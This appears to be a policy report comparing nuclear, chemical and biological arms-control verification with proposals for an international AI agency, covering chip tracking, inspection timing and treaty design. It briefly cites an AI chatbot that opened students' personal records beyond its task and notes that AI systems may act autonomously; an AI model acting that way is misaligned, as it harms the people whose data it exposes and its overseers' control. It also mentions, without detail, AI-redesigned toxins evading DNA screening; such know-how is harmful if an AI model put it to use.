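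The negotiators of the Partial Test Ban Treaty avoided the question of how to verify a ban on underground tests by leaving those tests out. The treaty, signed in August 1963, banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance with its own instruments. The superpowers then moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

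A treaty banning all nuclear tests took another 33 years. For two decades, the Group of Scientific Experts developed and tested ways to detect explosions remotely, before governments had agreed to any treaty that would use them. Its work contributed to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 and to a network of about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. The treaty has never taken effect because 44 named states must ratify it first. Eight had not done so when Baker wrote in 2023, and Russia withdrew its ratification later that year.

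Governments could adopt a fairly close AI counterpart to the partial ban by limiting only the training runs that are easy to detect through satellites, power records and chip sales, and leaving smaller projects alone. The history of underground testing suggests that developers might then spread work across smaller sites, or get more capability from finished models by running them for longer.

### Iraq's hidden programme

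The 1971 compromise had a serious weakness, because a state could build a bomb at a plant it had not declared. According to the specialists Baker cites, negotiators left this gap because they expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought most countries could not build a complete set of them, believed wider access was politically impossible, and had no good method for finding hidden sites.

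Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and later ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to those that inspectors visited. The IAEA learned of its extent only in 1991, after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the Gulf War. Rafael Grossi, who now heads the agency, has compared Iraq's significance for safeguards to Chernobyl's for safety.

The IAEA first found that it already had powers it had never used, such as taking environmental samples and demanding the designs of new plants earlier. Other changes needed new consent from states, so in 1997, six years after the exposure, its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that each state signs separately. It requires states to declare more, including mines, research without nuclear material and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. With some exceptions, inspectors can also visit any location to take samples.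 The protocol was in force in 132 states in 2021, but some states still refuse it.

Even with these powers, the agency relies mostly on national intelligence services to learn where to look, and Baker considers their tips irreplaceable. An AI agency would need similar help to find a secret data centre, but it would have no equivalent of swab samples to confirm the tip.

| Obstacle | Remedy | Time taken | Does AI have an equivalent? |
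|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals both want the bomb, so inspection seems useless | Inspect only the states that give it up | 25 years, from the 1946 report to the 1971 system | Yes, but the remedy would exempt the United States and China |
| The new agency has almost nothing to inspect | Take over inspections from the United States and cover more types of plant | 11 years, 1957–1968 | Partly. The sites exist, but no agency may enter them |
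| Companies fear industrial spying | Limit access to agreed points | About 8 years, from the NPT's signing in 1968 to Japan's ratification | Yes, in a worse form |
| Instruments cannot identify underground tests | Ban only the tests that states can detect from afar | 5 years of talks for the partial ban, 38 for the full one | Yes, for small or scattered projects |
| Inspectors miss secret sites | Wider declarations and access | 6 years after the exposure of Iraq | Yes, without particles as evidence |

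### Baker's case for optimism

Baker drew the most hopeful conclusions from this record. Working mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, he reviewed the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, the American–Soviet missile limits and the test bans, and looked for serious violations that each inspection system had failed to detect. The strongest system for each kind of treaty had no known major failure. Weaker earlier systems did fail, especially the 1971 safeguards, which failed to detect secret sites in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

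He then considered a narrow case for AI, a treaty on training runs that use very large numbers of specialised chips, with devices built into the chips to record what they do. He expected three main difficulties, and argued that nuclear negotiators had overcome each one at a similar or greater level:

- **Secrecy.** The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Under a 2010 treaty inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design.
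- **Cost.** States already accept very roughly similar costs for inspections at hundreds of nuclear sites.
- **Lack of precedent.** Every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. IAEA safeguards covered research reactors first, then every declared plant, and finally undeclared sites. Inspections at short notice, which governments once regarded as a violation of sovereignty, are now routine.

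Baker's optimism depends on two preparations. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand when politics allowed.

The clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, because few states have tested the strongest verification systems. Baker found only one country, Iran, that pursued a weapon while the Additional Protocol applied to it. He also matches each difficulty to a different nuclear treaty, which does not show that one AI treaty could overcome them all at once. He acknowledges that nuclear inspectors never had to work out what a computer had been doing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts anywhere can check, whereas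 methods for looking inside AI models are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

### Daley's three warnings

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, accepts that governments could monitor large training runs, but doubts that better technology would be enough. He imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let a joint body monitor it. Neither country would have to stop training, and each would gain only a warning of what the other was doing.

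Daley draws his warnings from scholars of arms control:

1. **The evidence comes with secrets attached.** To check the size of a training run, monitors might need to know about a country's chips, network traffic and workloads. This would also tell them how quickly it could mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks were.
2. **Better monitoring can be better spying.** A long series of harmless-looking reports may reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments once an analyst combines it with satellite images and hiring data. A government must also consider what future AI could extract from records collected today.
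3. **Politicians decide how much verification is enough.** In the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The effect was real but difficult to exploit, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it.

Daley's main claim is that these problems worsen one another. A government that fears spying restricts access, so doubts remain about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use the doubts to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. He expects AI to speed up this cycle because it improves both detection and espionage.

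The history of safeguards partly supports his view. West German and Japanese fears of spying narrowed inspectors' access, which helped Iraq hide its programme, and the scandal led to demands for far more access. But the system did not collapse, and dozens of governments accepted the Additional Protocol within a decade, after years in which inspectors had protected states' secrets. That experience took a generation to build, and an AI agency would start without it.

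Daley proposes to slow the cycle down. He thinks monitors should be able to show the inspected country exactly what they collected and kept, and independent teams should test possible ways of cheating before politicians argue about them. He wants scientists from both sides to begin joint trials now, as the Group of Scientific Experts did, but in short rounds instead of over two decades. He also wants detection to be fast, because finding a forbidden run after its developer has copied the model would be too late for a warning.

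### The sceptical reading

The same history supports a much gloomier account. The arms race that the Acheson-Lilienthal report was meant to prevent took place in the 25 years between the report and comprehensive safeguards. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the superpowers had fewer than 20 nuclear warheads in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and over 10,000 by 1959. The total passed 60,000 in the 1980s. An official history of the IAEA, quoted by Marginal Revolution, describes the agency as "essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race" for nearly forty years.

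The regime also left out the hardest cases, the nuclear powers inside and outside the NPT, and it did not stop North Korea from announcing its withdrawal in 2003 and testing a bomb three years later. A similar delay would matter more for AI because AI changes so much in a single year.

Some critics think the nuclear record is the wrong precedent for AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. It sees a competition between industrial bases over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy, which arms control has no means of regulating. This argument is strong against a treaty modelled on missile limits but weaker against one modelled on IAEA safeguards, which have always dealt with materials and plants in civilian industry. However, no safeguards system has tried to count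 talent.

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, warns against oversimplifying the nuclear side of the comparison. She argues that no natural boundary separated peaceful from dangerous nuclear work. Governments negotiated one, and most later crises were disputes about where it lay. Governments also adopted the tools they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones. This weakens the claim that AI is uniquely hard to regulate, but it gives no reason to expect that governments would accept effective tools for AI.

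Zaidi and Dafoe also find differences in both directions. They list verification among the things that are easier with nuclear weapons, but they noted in 2021 that Washington and Moscow had incompatible economic systems and knew less about each other than today's great powers do. Although relations have deteriorated since then, American and Chinese officials still have far better information about each other's companies than their predecessors had about Soviet factories.

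### Iran as a test of the IAEA

The 1971 safeguards missed Iran's plant at Natanz, but inspectors did much better under the Additional Protocol. They sampled three suspected sites that Iran had not declared and found particles of processed uranium at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed around "breakout time", the period a country would need to make enough material for a bomb once it decided to. The limits on Iran's uranium and centrifuges kept this at about a year, long enough for inspectors to raise the alarm and for governments to respond. After the United States left the deal, Iran gradually exceeded the limits, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

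Brundage notes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings, but Iran was bombed anyway. He calls the remaining uncertainty a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could not tell whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about that. He expects similar difficulties in AI but still favours an IAEA for it, and he thinks the 2015 deal might have prevented the crisis had it survived.

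Wasil argues that agreements on advanced AI need not last forever, because their purpose would be to give researchers time to make the technology safe. The Iran deal was a partial success by that standard, since it held Iran's programme back for several years before breaking down. An AI agreement would have less room for error if a developer could take the decisive step within hours, which Brundage suspects is possible.

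## Is biotechnology a closer match than nuclear technology?

In Iran, IAEA inspectors could swab a building for uranium. Anyone looking for biological weapons has much less evidence to work with, because most of the germs occur in nature and hospitals, universities and drug factories use the same equipment. An AI inspector would have a similar problem. The Biological Weapons Convention has also had no inspectors in the half-century since it took effect, so its history is evidence of what a ban can achieve without them.

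### Six features compared

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | None | Advanced chips, in huge numbers for training but small numbers for running a copy |
| Spread of knowledge | Designs leaked, but recipients lacked skill and material | Papers and genomes are public, but users need laboratory skill | Weights carry much of the developer's skill |
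| Copying | Impossible | Cultures grow by themselves | Anyone can copy a file exactly |
| Who does the work | Governments make the weapons | Companies, universities and governments | Mostly companies |
| Smallest useful site | A reactor or enrichment plant | A few rooms | A few rooms to run a model, a vast data centre to train a frontier one |
| Peaceful use of the same work | Reactor fuel | Vaccines and medicines | Almost any office or laboratory task |

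AI is closer to biology on most of these features, most clearly because both can be easily copied. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about a million descendants after ten hours (2^20), so a thief needs only a drop of a culture, and the laboratory's stock looks the same afterwards.

Biological work can also be small enough to hide. In 1999 and 2000 a Pentagon agency secretly built a germ plant in the Nevada desert with equipment bought on the open market. The agency wanted to learn what a terrorist could do and whether anyone could detect it. The plant made harmless bacteria that resemble anthrax.

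Knowledge spreads in both fields, but using it still takes more skill in biology. In 2017 expert virologists in Canada revealed that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from about $100,000 of mail-order DNA. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that struggled to make sarin, sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 but made nobody seriously ill, because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. AI could lower this skill barrier for novices.

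Counting materials can help expose a weapons programme even when none of them is scarce. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors with sweeping powers found that Iraq had imported almost 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, although its hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year. Growth medium is an ordinary product, but the quantity had no innocent explanation. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors learned of the imports only because Iraq, having lost the war, had to answer their questions.

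Medical and weapons work are even harder to tell apart in biology than in the nuclear industry. *Trump-Xi Summit*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, argues that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. It describes a case in which Anthropic's safeguards let Claude help a user whose research might have contributed to a weapon. The user's stated aim was attenuation, or weakening a germ, as vaccine makers do. Anthropic has tried to judge intent from the technical content of a request and details such as the user's country, institution and attempts to hide their identity. An inspector who found only the germ would not have this information.

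### A ban without inspectors

The BWC banned weapons that the United States had already decided it did not need. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969. His advisers believed that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and that biological weapons would mainly help poorer countries because they were cheap. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons because talks on chemical weapons were stuck. The Soviet Union, which had long resisted foreign inspectors, accepted a separate treaty in 1971, and states signed the BWC in April 1972. Western governments tolerated the lack of inspections partly because they thought the weapons had little military value.

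The Soviet Union started cheating almost at once. Wasil and colleagues date its secret programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. It employed more than 50,000 people, produced huge quantities of anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some germs for delivery by intercontinental missile. Much of the programme operated under cover of a civilian drug industry.

One accident nearly exposed the Soviet programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States raised its suspicions the following year, but the BWC gave nobody the right to visit the site, and Russia admitted the cause only in 1992. Western governments learned how large the programme was from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

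### The protocol that failed in 2001

BWC members began to study verification in 1991, and from 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have created an inspectorate. It would have worked in three ways:

1. States would declare the sites most relevant to the treaty, such as biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants.
2. Inspectors would visit some of the declared sites at random and could ask for clarification of anything doubtful.
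3. A member that suspected a violation could request an investigation, including at an undeclared site.

In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. His technical objection was that it would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". A state could make weapons in a small laboratory that it was not required to declare, while inspectors visited its vaccine plants.

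Mahley's other objection was that inspections could expose secrets. Drug companies feared that visitors would learn how they made their products, and an inspector could steal a valuable strain by taking a few cells. The US government also wanted to protect its biodefence work, which included projects like the Nevada plant. American drug companies lobbied against routine visits, whereas chemical manufacturers had helped to write the CWC.

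Negotiators could not easily have met both objections, because more declarations and visits would have made cheating harder but exposed more secrets. European governments thought an imperfect protocol was better than none. Iraq's growth medium supports this view to some extent, since inspectors can notice an oddity even when they cannot prove that a country is innocent. The same dilemma would be at least as sharp if inspectors asked to see an AI model's weights.

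### Talks in 2026

Verification returned to the formal agenda in 2022, when members set up a working group with 60 days of negotiation spread over four years. By February 2026 members clearly agreed that the next review conference, due in 2027, should create another group on compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They still disagreed about whether every measure must be legally binding. The United States wanted verification to cover only the duties not to make biological weapons and to destroy old ones. Many others wanted it to cover more, and some wanted to include the promise to share peaceful biotechnology.

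CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that members had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the text by the end of the August session. That figure overstates how close the talks were to success, because the agreed paragraphs bind no member unless the whole report passes. The remaining disputes were among the oldest. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out the dispute over transfers, in which some states want easier access to biological materials and technology and others insist on their right to refuse.

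The group works by consensus, so any member can stop it, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could implode without an agreement. James Lewis, a technology-policy specialist, thinks more participants make a meaningful agreement less likely, and the BWC talks fit that view. He therefore argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) that the UN is the wrong place to begin talks on AI.

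The group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December. Guterres urged members to finish the report that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. If they succeed, the review conference can set up a group to discuss verification, 26 years after the United States rejected the protocol.

### Trump's AI verification system

President Trump appeared to offer a quicker route in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC through "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, saw a political opening in the speech, because American officials had been lukewarm about binding verification for decades. But he reported that no BWC expert expected AI to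 close the verification gap alone, and that a growing number believed true verification might be impossible.

Little followed. The White House published no plan, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026). That December a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, told a lunchtime event in Geneva that AI could help with tasks such as filling in declarations and flagging worrying research. He said AI could possibly support verification eventually, but he did not mention AI when he discussed verification in his last paragraph. CBW Events' daily accounts of the August 2026 session record American questions about the phrase "legally-binding" but no American proposal for the promised system.

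An AI tool would also need data to analyse. It could compare declarations with scientific papers and trade records, but BWC members have not agreed to let anyone collect evidence inside their laboratories. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* concludes that such a system could improve how members share and interpret information, but could not create a verification regime they had not accepted. The same limit would apply to an AI agency that relied on software instead of access.

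### Controls outside the treaty

While diplomats argued, governments and companies built other controls. The most relevant to AI is the screening of DNA orders. Many laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies, which can check orders as follows:

1. Software compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous germs and toxins.
2. If it finds a match, an employee reviews the order.
3. The company checks who the customer is and whether the work has a legitimate purpose, and refuses the order if the answers are unsatisfactory.

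A group of leading DNA suppliers agreed on common screening rules in 2009, and its members say they account for about 80% of the market. Screening is voluntary in most countries, so a buyer refused by one supplier may find another. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested screening by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. Even after its makers improved it, the software missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. Laboratories can also buy machines to make short pieces of DNA themselves, without ordering from a supplier.

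The United States tried to make screening more common through a 2024 policy that required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The same order paused federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make germs more infectious or deadly. These funding conditions do not bind laboratories that use private or foreign money. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration is now reviving biosecurity work after cutting the departments responsible for it.

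Laboratory biosafety rules sort work into four levels, from ordinary benches to sealed rooms where staff wear suits with their own air supply. The World Health Organization publishes guidance, but national authorities decide whether to enforce it. The United States also requires laboratories that hold listed germs to register and vet their staff. It tightened these rules after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist with authorised access at the Army's biodefence laboratory.

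States disagree even about voluntary codes. At the August session, the United States proposed deleting a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists named after a Chinese city, while China resisted any wording weaker than "acknowledge".

*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), covers DNA screening and laboratory regulation under prevention, then has four more chapters on detecting outbreaks, tracing their source, responding and recovering. This breadth makes sense when no single control is reliable. Cloud companies, which rent out chips and could check their customers and those customers' work, are a fairly close counterpart in AI to DNA suppliers. Research funding gives governments much less influence over frontier AI than over biotechnology, because private investors pay for most frontier AI development.

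### Where the match breaks down

Biotechnology is a poor precedent for controlling frontier training. Training a new frontier model requires a large, conspicuous site, whereas the Nevada germ plant was small enough to escape notice. Mahley's objection about undeclared sites would therefore be much weaker against a limit on the largest training runs, but it would apply in full to a copied model running on a few dozen chips. Nuclear safeguards are a closer precedent for training, while biosecurity is closer once the weights have spread.

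AI also lacks the settled taboo that biological weapons carry. States banned the use of germs in war in 1925, 47 years before they banned possession, and no government today admits to having biological weapons. The Soviet Union lied about its programme because it could not defend it openly. Governments compete in public to lead in AI, however, and a country that trained a more powerful model would probably announce it proudly. An agreement to limit AI would therefore have to create a sense that the prohibited activity is wrong, which already existed when the BWC was negotiated.

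A state would also give up more by restricting AI than by renouncing biological weapons. NTI describes biological weapons as inexpensive and potentially devastating but slow and unpredictable, so armed forces lost little by renouncing them. Lewis adds that the weapons may infect the attacker. AI, by contrast, already helps with intelligence work and planning, and it earns money.

### What held biological weapons back?

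Wasil and colleagues conclude from the Soviet case that verification is essential and that AI agreements will need it. The case is strong evidence that a ban without inspections can fail on an enormous scale, but weaker evidence that inspections would have succeeded. In 1992 Russia agreed to let British and American teams visit its biological sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and never reached the main military laboratories.

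Inspectors could also have cleared the falsely accused. Fluegel notes that Russia has spent years spreading disinformation about US-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Without a trusted body to examine such claims, false accusations can persist as long as true ones. Rivals who suspected each other of secret AI projects would have the same problem.

Richard Guthrie, who writes CBW Events' reports, credits the BWC with a major part in preventing the spread of biological weapons that many commentators had feared. On this more hopeful view, a norm can restrain states even when nobody verifies compliance. Lewis's rival explanation is that the weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and he says attackers have used them only in a salad bar and a subway car. His explanation could be right, but his count is wrong. It omits the anthrax letters and Japan's germ attacks on China during the Second World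 War, and the poison that killed people on the Tokyo subway was sarin, a chemical.

Comparing chemical and biological weapons helps to separate the two explanations. The 1925 protocol banned the use of both, yet Iraq attacked Iran with gas in the 1980s, and Syria used chemical weapons even after joining the CWC. The norm held less well for the weapon that armies found easier to use, which supports Lewis. But the Soviet Union had overcome many of the practical problems of germ warfare and still never openly used its stockpile or even acknowledged it. The norm may have contributed to that restraint, though fear of nuclear retaliation would also explain it.

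If both explanations are partly true, a norm without inspectors is most likely to work against uses of AI that most armed forces already consider reckless, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. It would probably do little to stop a government from secretly training a model that it expected to provide a large military advantage.

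## Which differences should change the design of an agency?

A norm alone would probably not stop a government from training a powerful model in secret, so an agency meant to prevent this needs inspectors. Some of the eight differences leave inspectors with nothing useful to look at, while others allow a workable substitute or were also a problem for the nuclear and chemical regimes. The table applies the functional test to each difference and ranks them by how much of the borrowed function is lost even with the best substitute.

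| Rank | Difference | Function it damages | Best substitute | Design choice that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models copy at almost no cost | Counting and recall | None once the weights spread | Act before training or release, and set security standards for weights |
| 2 | Military use looks civilian | Inspecting for a forbidden purpose | One limit for everybody | Include military data centres, at least in the chip count |
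| 3 | Systems may act on their own | Inspection and certification | Isolation, alarms, evidence from separate equipment | Inspect training and internal tests as well as releases |
| 4 | Models change quickly | Standards and certification | Rules that members can amend by vote | Keep thresholds out of the main treaty text |
| 5 | No scarce material | Counting | Chips, while frontier training needs many of them | Track chips from the factory |
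| 6 | The winner may take all | Deterring cheats | Likelier detection, shared benefits | Let rivals check each other, and reward compliance |
| 7 | Experts dispute the harm | Winning governments' consent | Shared tests, conditional promises | Set up a scientific panel and agree red lines early |
| 8 | Companies build the models | Binding the developers | National law | Make each state answer for its own companies |

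### Why copying comes first

Once an AI model's weights have been copied, there is no remedy, because nobody yet knows how to verify that every copy is gone. South Africa dismantled six nuclear bombs around 1990, and IAEA inspectors could later check that its uranium was all accounted for. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why an AI developer could not give the same proof. Training spreads many instances of the weights across many chips and saves extra copies along the way, and a dishonest developer could extract a copy from its own hardware more easily than an outside thief could.

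The order of the next two differences depends on the agency's job. If it enforced one limit on everybody's training, inspectors would not have to judge anyone's purpose, and the only military problem left would be access. An agency that policed military uses would have to rank the military problem first. Other methods can partly make up for the problems autonomous behaviour creates, but only if inspectors see what happens inside the company before release.

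Speed ranks fourth because the Montreal Protocol and ICAO already have procedures for amending rules quickly. Critics most often cite the lack of a scarce material, but it ranks fifth because chips can serve much the same purpose as uranium for the largest training runs. The last three differences are mainly political. High stakes mean that inspectors need a better chance of detecting violations, but they do not change what inspectors can see. The CWC reached private companies through national law.

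Barnett's ratings give this order some support. The paper lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. All five rated almost impossible to reverse are technical, such as the release of a dangerous model. Three of the four rated reversible are political: company lobbying, weak enforcement and states' refusal to accept verification. These are one researcher's judgements, and Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

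High stakes and disputed harm are at the bottom of the list because treaty drafters can do little about them. Drafters cannot write political willingness into the text, but they can decide whether inspectors arrive before or after a model's weights have left the facility. Political refusal can also end suddenly, as Soviet opposition to safeguards did in 1963, whereas nobody can withdraw a published model. There is still a good case for reversing the list, and the reverse order is probably right as a forecast of whether an agency will exist. Panda and McKeon think that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and Barnett's own analysis shows that a refusal to accept verification would worsen every hardware problem on the list. On this view, even perfect tools are useless until Washington and Beijing let inspectors in.

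### What to inspect

An agency could inspect either chips and training runs or finished models. The first option is better suited to a technology that can be copied, because training a frontier model takes vast numbers of chips but running a copy takes only a few. A limit on training would therefore apply to a small number of large sites, while a limit on use would apply to almost anyone with a good server.

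The most detailed plan of this kind is MIRI's draft treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, took about four times the limit. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

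Low limits are harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides enforcement into three tasks: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the third to fail first. Satellites can usually pick out a data centre with about 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, but smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

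Under the earlier assumptions about training runs, 10,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in a hundred days. Four of the eight proposals cap training, one at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. An agency that searched for large sites could support the two caps at 10^27, but the lower two would depend on tracking chips. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

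Chip tracking would start with fairly good ownership data. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, still enough for three runs of 10^27 operations.

A limit on chips also becomes less effective as algorithms improve, so Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) identifies two facts that would help inspectors: researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and few people can advance the frontier. Barnett suggests regular interviews with these experts. Inspections that rely on these facts would work less well once AI systems did most of the research. Nuclear agreements also offer little precedent, because the IAEA's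 Additional Protocol makes states declare certain research but does not forbid it. A ban on improving general-purpose algorithms would restrict some ordinary university computer science, and would probably be the draft's hardest provision for a democracy to accept.

Much of the equipment for monitoring chips is also missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals rely on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and mathematical proofs of what a developer trained. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. This would be far more intrusive than the IAEA's monthly visits to plutonium stores, and a lot to ask of a company worried about its secrets.

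### When to inspect

MIRI's draft puts the main check before training, when a developer would have to ask for approval. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, proposes lighter checks that do not require anyone to slow down. Developers would register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline, and give independent auditors access to their test environments as well as their products.

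August, who audits AI systems, describes a university chatbot that had begun opening students' personal records to answer questions about the academic calendar. The engineers fixed it and kept no official record, because no rule required one. The European Union's AI Act would not have helped. Its duty to report serious incidents covers only high-risk systems, does not apply to them until December 2027, and leaves out near misses. Aviation handles near misses better. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, so regulators can learn from errors that did not cause a crash.

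The audits of test environments are the most important of August's three requirements, because registration before deployment would have missed the unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face attack. Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on both development and deployment.

Checks at each stage address different problems. Only a check before training can prevent a dangerous model from being created. Checks during training and testing address autonomous behaviour, and a test before release is the last chance to stop open weights from spreading. Incident reports after release help regulators keep up with new models. The earlier checks expose more secrets, so an agency that began with incident reports and release tests would meet less resistance, but it would be weakest against the top-ranked difference.

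### Whom to bind

Wasil and colleagues include the certification of national regulators among the common proposals for AI. Robert Trager and colleagues developed the idea as "jurisdictional certification" in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies or models, by checking whether their regulators met international standards. Members could then refuse to import goods made with the help of AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

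This design borrows from ICAO's audits and from the closing of airports to badly supervised airlines. It deals well with private companies, because each state would have to license its own developers to keep its certificate. Brookings points out that bank regulation works similarly, with national regulators enforcing the Basel capital standards. But the design covers only civilian AI, so military projects would escape it. Trade pressure also works less well on countries that their trading partners depend on, and few governments could manage without American software if the United States failed its audit.

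Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, lead a coalition that offers other states security and access to AI infrastructure if they join and imposes sanctions on those that refuse. This would cover the leading AI developers from the beginning, which the NPT never did for the leading nuclear powers. But it depends on American and Chinese consent, which is the hardest to get. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist today and that their plan would give up America's lead. In September, Trump instead gathered AI executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

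An agency that binds states also raises the question of who runs it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that poorer countries could end up with a verification system that they can use but not govern. The IAEA's board is a possible compromise. It reserves 13 of its 35 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology, and members elect the other 22, taking regional balance into account. A similar board for AI would give the leading powers a permanent voice without leaving every decision to them.

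### How the rules change

Guterres told a summit in Barbados in November that the ability to govern AI must evolve "just as quickly as the technology itself", and asked for a framework with independent oversight by next year. Whether an agency can adapt that quickly will depend largely on its voting rule.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty states coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, decides by consensus, and other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to its lists. MIRI's draft treaty tries to avoid this problem by having few decision-makers. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, could change the compute thresholds after the treaty took effect, with advice from a technical body. Two governments can decide faster than forty, but either could stop the council from acting by walking out over an unrelated dispute,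 such as one about Taiwan or trade.

A safer arrangement would combine features of the older treaties. The main text would fix the purpose and the duty to admit inspectors. An annex would hold the numbers. Every six months a technical body would propose new numbers, which would take effect unless a set majority objected. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, any verification system must specify what it certifies, what triggers closer scrutiny, and how the response escalates. The triggers would belong in the annex because they will become outdated fastest. The escalation rules would belong in the main text because governments will want to know what they are risking before they sign.

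An easy amendment process lets members loosen limits quickly as well as tighten them. The Montreal Protocol's members mostly tightened theirs, but substitutes for the harmful chemicals were becoming available. AI companies have no substitute for larger models to offer their customers. Drafters could require a larger majority to raise a limit than to lower it.

### One agency or several

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, wrote the standard account of how to divide the work. They describe four possible bodies, each with existing precedents:

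| Body | Job | Precedents | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on risks and benefits | The UN's climate panel | Thin research, political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps check compliance | ICAO, IAEA, Financial Action Task Force | Rapid change, reluctant states |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi (the vaccine alliance), the IAEA's fuel bank | Dual use, weak infrastructure |
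| AI Safety Project | Do safety research together | CERN, the ITER fusion project | Access to models, taking experts away from leading laboratories |

Ho and colleagues leave open whether one organisation should do several of these jobs. They also expect that checking compliance between rival great powers would be very difficult.

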